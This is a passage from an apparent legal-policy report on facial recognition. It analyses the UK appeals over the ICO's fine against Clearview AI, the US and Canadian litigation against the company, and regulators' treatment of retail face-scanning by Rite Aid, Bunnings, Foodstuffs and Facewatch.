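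Clearview's customers used the pictures and linked web pages to learn about a suspect's job, habits, friends and movements, and sometimes to work out where to arrest him. The tribunal therefore found that the customers were monitoring behaviour. It thought that Clearview itself was not, because turning faces into numbers and filing them by similarity reveals nothing about what anyone did. But the customers could not have done their monitoring without the database, so Clearview's work was related to that monitoring.

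This should have been enough for territorial scope, but the ICO lost on material scope because all of Clearview's customers worked in criminal law enforcement or national security outside the UK and EU. The ICO accepted that one state does not regulate another's police. The tribunal concluded that Clearview's own processing was exempt too.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO said at the time that the ruling concerned only an exemption for foreign law enforcement and did not stop the regulator from acting against other companies abroad. That was true, but the exemption would have covered Clearview's entire business. Under it, a company could collect images of everyone's face in Britain and stay outside British data protection law by selling only to foreign police.

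The ICO sought permission to appeal in November 2023. Clearview's Mulcaire called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI* (2023). The ICO got permission in January 2025, and Privacy International joined the case that April, according to Brick Court Chambers.

### Does serving foreign police take a company outside the law?

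Three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard the appeal in June 2025 and ruled for the ICO on 6 October. They found that the First-tier Tribunal had given almost no reasoning for its conclusion on material scope. It had explained why Clearview's customers might be exempt and then treated Clearview as exempt too, which the judges called a non sequitur.

They had to choose between three interpretations of "outside the scope of Union law". The ICO thought the phrase covered everything the EU has no power to regulate, including foreign governments, but not a private company that sells to them. Clearview wanted it to include private companies whose work is closely connected to a state's essential functions. Its barrister, Anya Proops, who later represented the Met in *Thompson and Carlo*, argued that a police officer uploading a photograph and Clearview returning the results are two parts of the same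 activity, so regulating Clearview's part would indirectly regulate foreign police.

The judges adopted Privacy International's narrower reading, that the phrase only marks the line between the EU and its member states, which have kept control of matters such as national security. They compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules would have no reason to cover people who never joined. The phrase therefore does not concern foreign governments or their suppliers.

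Foreign governments are still exempt, but under international law rather than the GDPR. That exemption can extend to a private company that acts as a state's agent or uses the state's sovereign powers, but Clearview did not claim to do either.

Doing so would have been awkward for Clearview. On territorial scope, it wanted to show that it was independent of its customers and did not know what they did with the results, but on material scope it wanted to show that its work and theirs were inseparable. To reconcile the two positions, it concentrated on the moment when it and the police exchange data.

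The judges did not see why that moment should decide the matter. Clearview had copied and sorted the pictures long before any officer uploaded a photo, and most of the people in them will never be the subject of a search. The judges saw the exchange as an ordinary transaction between two parties doing separate jobs.

Clearview's argument has some basis. If the ICO's order makes the database smaller, a detective in Brazil loses evidence that Brazilian law may allow him to use. But many rules on suppliers affect foreign police. Restrictions on exporting surveillance equipment do, for example, and they do not make the manufacturer part of the police.

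The ICO also pointed to a gap that Clearview's approach could create. British police have their own data protection rules, which do not apply to private suppliers. If a supplier were exempt from the general law because its customer was a police force, its part of the work might not be covered by any data protection law. The judges said this would be surprising but did not need to decide the point.

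### Can a machine monitor people when nobody is watching?

Much of the argument was about territorial scope. Clearview said that monitoring means actively watching or studying someone. It said its crawlers gather pictures automatically, nobody at the company can see the results, and the database sorts people by their faces, not by what they have done.

The Upper Tribunal disagreed, using the example of a hotel that leaves a security camera running in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could look at it if necessary. The judges took the same view of Clearview's database, holding that automatically collecting, sorting and storing information can count as monitoring if the information is intended for later use in profiling people, even if someone else does the profiling.

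They also thought it made no difference that Clearview sorted by face, because someone who wants to follow a person's behaviour would naturally file the information by person. The evidence included nearly a hundred pages on one man. The pictures and captions suggested that he might have a child and a partner, and had been in Memphis. The pictures showed him smoking, performing music and carrying a handgun, and they included more than one police mugshot. Clearview had gathered all of this before any customer searched for him.

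This seems the more realistic view of how surveillance works now. The First-tier Tribunal had looked only at the mathematical step of creating and filing templates, which reveals little on its own. But Clearview stores the pictures and web links with the templates, and it marketed the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them. A test that required a human observer would exempt the largest databases, since no human could look through them.

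But the definition is very broad. An ordinary search engine also gathers information about people automatically, and users often search for a person's name to find out what she has done. The judges relied on Clearview's purpose of serving investigators and on how it organised its data around individuals. Those features distinguish it from most search engines, but future cases will have to settle how much of each is needed to meet the definition.

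### Can one company's work relate to another's monitoring?

The judges also considered what would follow if they were wrong and Clearview did not monitor anyone itself. Clearview argued that the GDPR was aimed only at whoever did the monitoring. Proops conceded that her client would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words "related to". But she said the judges should choose the narrowest possible meaning, because a country should be slow to regulate companies beyond its borders.

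The Upper Tribunal accepted that courts usually presume a law does not apply abroad. But the GDPR expressly applies to some companies abroad, so the tribunal saw no need to strain its wording to limit its reach. The law refers to "the monitoring" of people's behaviour and does not require the company processing the data to do the monitoring itself. Clearview knew broadly how its customers used the service because it had sold it for that purpose.

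Clearview also argued that its customers' monitoring should not count because the customers were exempt. The judges rejected this too, because the ICO had sent its notices to Clearview, and a foreign police force's exemption does not extend to Clearview.

The ICO also tried, unsuccessfully, to rely on the 721 searches by British organisations during the trial period. These searches would have been a much simpler link to the UK, at least for that period, but the ICO had left them out of its written case before the First-tier Tribunal. The judges held that the tribunal had made no legal error by not considering them.

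The title of Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* slightly overstates the outcome. The judges found that the ICO had jurisdiction and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections. That tribunal could still cancel or reduce the fine.

### The Court of Appeal hearing

Before that could happen, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to a 19 December 2025 update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Proops again represented Clearview, and Timothy Pitt-Payne led for the regulator, according to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (2026).

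Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues, relying on Privacy International's written argument:

- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers
- whether it is exempt because it provides the service to foreign states

Clearview has to win on the first issue, whether it monitors people itself. According to Privacy International, the appeal fails if it does, because Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities. Clearview also has to win on at least one of the other two issues, which are whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring and whether their status protects it.

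Clearview told the court that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). The ICO defended the Upper Tribunal's ruling. Privacy International agreed on monitoring and focused its own argument on the exemption, saying that only governments can claim this kind of protection.

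The point about deletion may well be correct, given how little Clearview knows about where people live. But it is a weak argument about jurisdiction, because the burden of obeying an order does not show that the regulator had no power to make it. It belongs in a later hearing on whether the order is proportionate. The judges might also wonder how the order could end Clearview's business when the company has carried on despite similar orders from Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands. One answer is that Clearview takes British orders more seriously, or at least thinks an American customer or investor might.

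The ICO seems to have the stronger case, particularly on the first issue, because Clearview collects information about people's lives specifically for investigators to use. But the Upper Tribunal's definition of monitoring is broad enough that the Court of Appeal could narrow it. If it did, the exemption for serving foreign states would become decisive. Clearview might then win on its services to governments but not on those to private contractors, because the Upper Tribunal found too little evidence that the contractors shared their governments' immunity.

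No judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026. If Clearview were to win outright, the fine and the deletion order would be overturned, and British law would not stop a foreign company from building a similar database for foreign police. British police forces that used such a database would still have to follow their own data protection rules.

If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal will have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether £7.5 million is the right amount. Clearview could appeal that decision too. The ICO could try to collect the money only after all this, and it would have the same difficulty as the French because Clearview's offices and servers are in the United States.

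## Clearview AI in American and Canadian courts

Clearview has been able to ignore European fines because its offices and servers are in the United States. It cannot ignore American courts, which can seize its money or hold its managers in contempt. But the United States has no general federal data protection law, and the lawsuits that most threatened the company relied on a law that covers only Illinois.

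### The Illinois act

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt, raising fears that it would sell their fingerprints. Before a business takes a person's fingerprint or makes a template of their face, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get their written consent. It cannot sell the data even if they agree. Judges have applied the act to templates that software makes from ordinary photographs, though it does not cover the photographs themselves.

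Anyone whose data a business takes without consent can sue. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs do not have to show a loss. Showing a loss is the main difficulty for people seeking compensation under the GDPR. The act sets damages at $1,000 if the business was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately.

In 2023 the same court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award, and a federal appeals court has since applied that limit to cases already under way, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

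The National Law Review puts Clearview's database at more than 60 billion images, or over seven for every person alive. Suppose it contains only one in ten of the 12.8 million people in Illinois, with five pictures of each. The table shows what Clearview would owe if all of those people sued and won.

| | Negligent ($1,000) | Reckless or deliberate ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One award per person | $1.28 billion | $6.4 billion |
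| One award per picture | $6.4 billion | $32 billion |

Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, and even the smallest figure in the table is nearly six times that. Awards of $1,000 each to 225,000 people, fewer than one in 50 Illinois residents, would equal the company's entire value. The 2024 amendment therefore makes little difference to Clearview, which could not pay under either method of counting. A judge can award less than the fixed sum, but a company in this position has a strong reason to settle before a judge sets the amount.

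### The ACLU settlement

The ACLU sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020, together with groups that work with survivors of domestic violence and other people who have particular reason to fear that a stranger could identify them from a photograph. The plaintiffs wanted a court order to change Clearview's practices, not damages.

The settlement of May 2022 permanently bars Clearview from giving private businesses or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, unless the Illinois act would allow it. For five years, Clearview also cannot give access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police. It had to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results, and to stop giving police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge.

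The exception matters because the Illinois act does not apply to public bodies or to contractors working for them. Federal agencies and police in the other 49 states could remain customers. Police in Illinois can return in May 2027, when the five years end, unless the legislature changes the law.

In May 2020, when other people suing under the Illinois act were asking for an injunction, Clearview told a federal court that it was cancelling all its private accounts. The ACLU settlement therefore banned a line of business that Clearview had already given up. The ban was still valuable because the company could otherwise have resumed selling searches to shops, landlords and employers as soon as the lawsuits ended.

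### A share of the company instead of cash

People across the country had also brought class actions, in which a few named claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judicial panel sent eleven of these cases to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a judgment of the federal appeal court there, explains how the cases led to an unusual settlement.

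The first negotiations failed because Clearview could not afford a large payment. The two sides then agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, payable if Clearview sold its shares to the public, merged or was bought. At the January 2024 valuation, the stake was worth about $51.75 million. Like the founders' holdings, it would shrink if new investors came in. A retired judge acting for the class could sell the stake, or ask instead for 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval, as long as he did so by 30 September 2027.

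Each Illinois resident in the database would get ten shares of this money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If the database included the whole US population and everyone claimed, an Illinois resident would receive about 72 cents, a Californian 36 cents and a Texan 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. If only one person in a hundred claimed, these amounts would rise to $72, $36 and $7.

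The settlement placed no new restrictions on Clearview's business. Biometric Update reports that 23 state attorneys general opposed it, and Wainer's *Take It at Face Value* describes the group as bipartisan. They objected that the victims would profit from the growth of the business that had wronged them. They also said that class members might get nothing, whereas similar settlements had guaranteed a fixed sum, such as the $650 million that Facebook paid. Among other changes, they suggested a universal opt-out, which would have left people free to seek an injunction.

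Coleman approved the settlement on 20 March 2025. She accepted that it resulted from hard bargaining and was in line with other settlements under the Illinois act, given how little money Clearview had. The mediator had told her that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. If the class had won at trial, Clearview would probably have gone bankrupt and left class members with little or nothing. Coleman had concerns about surveillance and racial inequity, but said it was not her job at that stage to decide whether Clearview's business was legal.

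None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had other ideas, including continuing to sue until Clearview went bankrupt. This would have been a poor way to get money, but someone who mainly wanted Clearview to stop might reasonably have preferred it. However, the database would probably have been the most valuable thing left to sell, and the risk of such a sale is what led Illinois to pass its act.

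### Why the appeal court set the settlement aside

Two members of the nationwide class appealed, and the consumer group Public Citizen represented them. On 13 July 2026 the three appeal judges overturned Coleman's approval, but for a narrower reason than most of the critics had given.

Everyone who had approved the settlement on behalf of the class came from one of the four favoured states. Nobody had negotiated only for the people who would get a single share, although every extra share for Illinois residents left less for them. The judges thought Illinois residents probably deserved more, because their claims were stronger. But they could not tell whether a ratio of ten to one was fair when the people getting one share had no representative.

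The judges rejected the main objections to the stake itself. They reasoned that an uncertain payment could be adequate when the alternative was a bankrupt defendant, and that the class would gain if Clearview's value rose. They called the complaint about victims profiting "thoughtful", but said its importance depended on whether Clearview was still breaking the law, and the objectors had not identified any statute that its current practices clearly violated. The settlement also did not need an injunction, because the ACLU had already obtained one on the strongest claims.

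The complaint about profiting seems less serious in practice than in principle, since few people would start supporting mass scraping for the sake of 72 cents. The objection that class members would have given up their claims while Clearview carried on as before is harder to answer. Hamilton essentially answers that most of those claims were weak. That is fair for people in states without a biometric privacy law, who relied mainly on a claim of unjust enrichment.

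The case is back with Coleman. The parties could agree on much the same deal with a separate representative for the nationwide class, but this time Coleman would have to examine Clearview's revenue herself and consider why all the original representatives had refused. No new settlement appears to have been approved by early December 2026, more than six years after the first lawsuits, and the class has received nothing.

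### Four Canadian commissioners

Canada has general privacy laws for businesses, so its regulators did not need a biometrics law to investigate Clearview. The federal privacy commissioner and those of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec began a joint investigation in early 2020. Clearview left the Canadian market that July, before the investigation ended.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (February 2021) concluded that the company had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. Clearview had collected people's facial data without consent, for a purpose a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. The commissioners told it to stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting the facial data of people in Canada and delete what it had already collected. Clearview confirmed that it had stopped serving Canadian clients but said the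 other two demands were impossible to meet.

In June 2021 the federal commissioner also found against the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *RCMP’s use of Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology violated Privacy Act* (2021) says that officers' hundreds of searches of Clearview's database were unlawful because the company had compiled it illegally. On this view, a police force has to check how its supplier got the data, much as *Bridges* requires a British force to check its supplier's software for bias. The RCMP accepted all the recommendations but disputed some of the findings, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2021).

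The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had no power to issue binding orders to companies, and publicly complained about this. The three provincial commissioners had that power, and in December 2021 they ordered Clearview to follow the joint report's recommendations. Clearview challenged all three orders in court.

### British Columbia and Alberta compared

| | British Columbia | Alberta |
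|---|---|---|
| First ruling | December 2024 | May 2025 |
| Does the province's law apply to Clearview? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the "publicly available" exception, as written, cover social media? | No | No |
| Was Clearview's purpose reasonable? | No | No |
| Did the exception breach freedom of expression? | Clearview did not argue this | Yes, because it was too narrow |
| Was the order upheld? | Yes | Yes |

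Jurisdiction was a much simpler question in British Columbia than in Britain, where Clearview and the ICO have argued for more than four years about what counts as monitoring. A Canadian province can regulate an outside company that has a "real and substantial connection" to it. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026), the province's Court of Appeal found that Clearview had such a connection because it systematically collected faces there, even after it had stopped selling to local clients.

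Clearview had argued that it was indifferent to location and so had no particular link to British Columbia. The judges reasoned instead that if the company could not build its database without taking faces from everywhere, then access to British Columbia was essential to its business. Clearview warned that a single photograph of a resident could bring any company in the world under the province's law, but Iyer replied that this case involved billions of images.

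Both provinces let companies use personal information without consent if it appears in a publication such as "a magazine, book or newspaper". The British Columbia judges thought it reasonable to exclude social media. Newspapers choose what they print, whereas people on social media post their own material and may later change or remove it. If everything visible online counted as a publication, people would lose that control once a crawler had copied their posts.

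Clearview also objected that the order to make "best efforts" to delete people's data was too vague. The court said such orders were common in privacy cases. Clearview had never explained why it could not filter out British Columbians as it had Illinois residents, so it was reasonable to make the company work out with the commissioner what it could do.

### Is scraping a form of expression?

In Alberta, Clearview argued that the consent requirement violated its freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Justice Colin Feasby partly agreed. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, he thought that copying web pages with a bot was not expressive in itself but became so when it was a step towards telling customers something, as Clearview did by returning search results.

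According to Blakes, another law firm, Feasby reasoned that the narrow exception amounted to a ban because a company cannot ask billions of people for consent. The rule would also have applied to ordinary search engines, which index personal information on social media without consent. Feasby saw no good enough reason for such a broad rule. He struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so "publication" now covers anything that someone has intentionally made public.

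Clearview still lost, because Alberta's law separately requires a reasonable purpose, and Feasby accepted that mass identification for profit was not one. An ordinary search engine and a face search engine might copy the same photograph, but probably only the ordinary one would pass this test. Purpose seems a better basis for drawing the line than the type of website the photograph came from.

The wider exception leaves it unclear whose intention counts when a friend posts a group photograph, or a stranger posts one with someone in the background. The test of purpose could also weaken over time, because Feasby said that social practice affects what a reasonable person considers appropriate. If enough companies scrape faces, people may come to expect it, and the companies would then benefit from having ignored the rule.

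Clearview had tried a similar defence in Illinois under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In August 2021 the judge in the ACLU's case, Pamela McLean Meyerson, accepted that the amendment gave the company's work some protection but held that the Illinois act was a justified limit on it. The act was easier to defend than Alberta's rule because it applies only to biometric data. A search engine can index photographs without consent, but a company that turns them into templates must get it.

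The British Columbia and Alberta cases may not be over. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 to hear an appeal from British Columbia, according to the court's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), but it is unclear whether the court has agreed. OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), which the commissioner has kept up to date, lists an appeal in Alberta for 9 October 2026, but no decision appears to have followed yet. The Quebec challenge was still undecided in May 2026. A proposed Canadian class action over the RCMP's searches is also still pending, since an appeal court revived it in July 2025.

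### What changed Clearview's conduct most

The Illinois act has had the largest effect. It gave Clearview a reason to drop its private customers in 2020, and the ACLU settlement under the act made that change permanent nationwide. The act also produced the opt-out for Illinois residents. Hamilton notes that Clearview has since extended the opt-out to other states whose new privacy laws required it, or stopped doing business there. Other causes may have contributed, including bad publicity after the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020.

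The act worked because the damages were large enough to destroy the company, people could sue without waiting for a regulator, and the courts could enforce an order where Clearview does business. The European authorities lacked this combination. The class action used the same act but has so far achieved much less, mainly because its lawyers bargained for money that Clearview did not have.

Clearview seems to have left the Canadian market because of the investigation, before anyone ordered it to leave. The later provincial orders went further than the ACLU settlement because they required the company to stop both collecting faces and selling access. But there is no sign that Clearview has stopped collecting faces, and a Canadian regulator would have much the same trouble as a French one in forcing it to.

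These changes all concern who can search the database, which has kept growing, from about three billion images when the commissioners investigated to more than 60 billion. Clearview could give up private customers and still sell to the police, but giving up most of its pictures would be harder. That is probably why it told the English Court of Appeal, as Burt reported, that an order to delete them could end its business.

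## Shops that scan their customers

A shop that uses live facial recognition against thieves works much like police with a camera van, but scans everyone who comes through its doors. Regulators in four countries have examined such systems since 2021, with very different results. The American regulator banned a pharmacy chain for five years from using such a system. New Zealand's regulator accepted a supermarket trial that it had recommended, and Britain's regulator found a long list of breaches but took no action. In Australia, a tribunal overturned the most important part of the regulator's finding against a hardware chain.

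### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used live facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had no general data protection law to enforce against the company, so it relied on its power to stop "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

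In its complaint, the FTC (2023) based its claim of injury on what Rite Aid's staff did after false alerts. They followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, accused them of theft in front of their families and called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Customers could hardly avoid this, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras and instructed its staff not to. The FTC said little about the benefits except that they did not outweigh the harm.

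The FTC argued that Rite Aid had scanned its customers carelessly, not that scanning every customer was unfair in itself. A chain with accurate software and well-trained staff might therefore not have broken the law.

Much of Rite Aid's carelessness involved the photographs on its watchlist. The company told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they added tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were blurry or badly lit stills from security cameras, and some were photographs of a screen. Rite Aid had rules on image quality but often ignored them. It never asked either of its software suppliers for evidence of accuracy, although one had used its contract to disclaim all responsibility for misidentification. Employees usually received alerts without a similarity score, so they could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

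Rite Aid could not say how often the system was wrong, because staff did not record the outcome of about two-thirds of alerts in the period the FTC examined. The FTC instead showed errors by finding photographs that had produced alerts in more shops than one person could have visited. One photograph produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. Another, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, had produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly all in or near Los Angeles.

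The false alerts were probably not spread evenly. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas, so a shop there was about six times as likely to have it. Alerts in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian were also more likely to have low scores, which made them more likely to be false. In one case, employees called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave before they realised that the system had matched her to a photograph of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

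The FTC treated this unequal risk as something Rite Aid should have foreseen and tested for, and did not need to show that the company meant to discriminate. On this reading of the law, an American pharmacy must check its software for bias, but an American police force need not. In Britain, the police must check and a pharmacy need not. Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's reading was correct.

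### Deleting the models as well as the photographs

The December 2023 settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If the company uses any similar biometric system after that, it must test the system first, tell people in writing when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them, and shut the system down if errors put customers at risk. The settlement does not include a fine.

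Rite Aid also had to delete its photographs and, as the FTC explained, any data, models or algorithms derived from them. This is a stronger remedy than deleting the photographs alone, because a model trained on people's faces works without the original pictures, and a company that kept the model would keep most of what it had gained. For a business that sells its model, losing it could cost more than a fine.

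The FTC's deletion order had little effect on Rite Aid, because the company had bought its software from others and stopped using it in 2020. The suppliers had more to lose if they had used Rite Aid's photographs to improve their products. According to the FTC, the order requires Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the photographs and any products developed from them, but the suppliers were not defendants, so it would be harder to make them comply. Someone would also have to establish which models were trained on which photographs, which is difficult if a supplier has combined data from many customers.

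The ban had little practical effect on Rite Aid either. The company was already bankrupt when it settled, and closed its last shops in October 2025. The case was mainly useful as a warning to other retailers, and it is unclear whether the FTC still pursues such cases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

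### Which parts of the Bunnings finding survived

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used live facial recognition in just over 60 shops between November 2018 and November 2021. It was looking for people it had identified as violent or as repeat thieves. If a customer did not match, the system deleted their data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

In October 2024 Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, found that Bunnings had broken the law in several ways. The company asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to consider the matter afresh, and the tribunal ruled on 4 February 2026.

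| Question | Commissioner, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a scan lasting milliseconds count as collecting sensitive information? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Bunnings need customers' consent? | Yes | No |
| Did it tell customers enough? | No | No |
| Did its privacy policy cover facial recognition properly? | No | No |
| Did it have adequate procedures, including a proper risk assessment? | No | No |

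Australian companies normally need consent to collect biometric data. Pointon Partners' *To scan or not to scan* sets out the exception that Bunnings relied on. A company does not need consent if it has reason to suspect unlawful activity related to its business and "reasonably believes" that collecting the data is necessary to take appropriate action.

Kind and the tribunal disagreed about which problem the cameras had to solve. Kind considered all crime in the shops, including crime by first-time offenders, whom a watchlist cannot catch. The tribunal considered only repeat offenders, which made the cameras look much more useful. King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that the tribunal also took "necessary" to mean more than helpful but less than essential.

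The more important disagreement was about proof. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Kind in effect expected Bunnings to prove that it needed the technology, and gave weight to limitations such as offenders covering their faces. The tribunal asked only whether Bunnings could reasonably have believed that it needed the technology. The tribunal still had to consider whether the cameras worked, whether a less intrusive alternative existed and whether the intrusion was proportionate, but it did not have to agree with Bunnings on these points.

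The tribunal accepted that Bunnings had a serious problem with violence. Its shops are very large, have several entrances and sell axes and screwdrivers. The tribunal also accepted that staff were safer approaching a known offender at the door than challenging someone already carrying stolen goods, according to OHS Reps' *Bunnings wins appeal to use facial recognition*. It cited the large number of matches and alerts as evidence that the system worked. This was evidence that the cameras recognised people, but not that they reduced theft or violence. It was enough because the test was what Bunnings could reasonably believe.

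This is in some tension with the tribunal's finding that Bunnings should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. A company that has not properly assessed the effect on its customers is in a weak position to judge that the effect is justified. The tribunal seems to have relied on the system's design, particularly the near-instant deletion, to make up for the lack of a proper assessment.

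The breaches the tribunal upheld are easy to fix. A retailer can put up clear signs, mention facial recognition in its privacy policy and write the required assessment, and then scan everyone who enters. Bunnings had argued that telling customers about the scanning would help offenders, but the tribunal thought it might deter them.

Kind did not appeal. In *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, published by her office, the OAIC, she told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". The OAIC has since updated its guidance to follow the ruling.

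The next test case involves Kmart, a discount chain that used facial recognition to detect refund fraud. Kind ruled against it in August 2025. The tribunal is reviewing that decision too, and hearings are due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Bunnings won largely because of the danger to its staff and customers. If Kmart wins without a comparable threat of violence, far more shops could rely on the exception.

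### The supermarket trial in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island franchises more than 300 shops in New Zealand. When it wanted to use facial recognition, the country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a trial and then monitored it. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports 225,972,004 face scans and 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

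Even if every unconfirmed alert was false, only about one in 420,000 scans produced a false alert. But the cameras often scanned the same person more than once, so the risk on each visit was higher than the rate per scan. They made over 42,000 scans per shop per day, probably several times the number of customers. Up to 31% of the alerts were false, compared with about 0.5% of the Met's. A shop with few wanted people among its customers can expect a high share of false alerts even if its software is good.

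RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) describes safeguards that included having two employees check each match before anyone acted on it and keeping children off the watchlists. RNZ reports that staff still approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave. A woman in Rotorua took her case to a tribunal.

The true number of mistakes could be higher. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen points to 117 cases in which the checks may have failed. Webster's inquiry estimated that up to 13 of these were actual failures, and in the other 104 the shops' notes did not make clear what had happened. The figure of 117 is therefore a maximum, and the shops' records are too poor to give a more precise one.

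### Did the cameras prevent violence?

The trial's independent evaluator estimated that the cameras reduced serious harm by 16% and prevented about 115 serious incidents, including assaults, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). These figures imply that the 25 shops would otherwise have had about 720 such incidents. The estimated reduction averages between four and five incidents per shop over seven months, or one incident for about every two million face scans.

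The evaluator originally planned to estimate the effect by comparing the shops with similar ones that had no cameras. Sagen notes that those similar shops did not report regularly enough, so the evaluator instead compared how results changed over time. The cameras were not assigned at random, so if shops joined after an unusually bad period, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Foodstuffs also paid the evaluator, which does not make the result wrong but is a reason to want someone else to repeat the evaluation.

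The estimated effect is smaller in the newer figures. The evaluator estimates that the cameras prevented 369 serious incidents and reduced serious harm by 13% from the start of the trial to July 2026. That is about 16 incidents a month during the trial and 12 afterwards. The drop could be chance, or offenders may have adapted. The estimated fall in shoplifting over the whole period was larger, at 23%.

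Webster found the trial lawful because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. The system deleted nearly all faces within a minute, and shops did not share their watchlists. He required further improvements before Foodstuffs used the system permanently or in more shops. These included a higher threshold and, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, monitoring for accuracy and skin tone.

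Webster wanted the threshold raised from 90% to 92.5%, and Foodstuffs chose 93%. The company calls the figure an "accuracy level", but it is a similarity score.

The request to monitor skin tone reflected a gap in the evidence about the software, which comes from Australia. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) warns that the software lacks training data for New Zealand's population. Webster could not be confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, and relied on human checks to reduce the remaining risk. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* had not accepted human checks as a substitute for testing the software, though the court was applying a duty that binds only public bodies.

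Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, cited the trial to justify one of its own, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

### Facewatch: breaches without a penalty

In Britain, shops can buy live facial recognition from Facewatch, a company that also runs a shared watchlist. When one shop adds a suspected thief to the list, the system can alert other subscribing shops if that person enters.

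The ICO told Facewatch in February 2022 that it had broken data protection law. Five months later, Big Brother Watch complained about the use of Facewatch in Southern Co-op supermarkets. The letter closing the investigation (ICO, 2023) lists breaches of the rules on fairness, storage, biometric data, criminal records and children's rights, among others. Facewatch had also failed to balance its own interests against those of the people it scanned. The ICO nevertheless concluded that "regulatory action is not required".

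The ICO's reason was that Facewatch had changed, or was changing, its practices. Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner at the ICO, wrote that Facewatch had begun to focus on repeat offenders and people who committed significant offences, had appointed a data protection officer, and had protected vulnerable people from being put on the list. The ICO removed most of the details from the published letter, so outsiders cannot judge whether the changes dealt with each breach.

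Facewatch then advertised that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with the law. In May 2023 the ICO told the company that this was misleading, and Facewatch apologised and withdrew the claim. One risk of closing a case without a formal decision is that the company can describe the outcome to its customers before anyone else has seen the findings.

Big Brother Watch (2023) called the decision deeply disappointing and contrasted it with Spain, where the regulator had fined a supermarket chain €2.5 million for using live facial recognition. Both regulators were applying the GDPR, or Britain's version of it. The Spanish regulator found that the chain had no lawful basis for using the technology and that its use was neither necessary nor proportionate.

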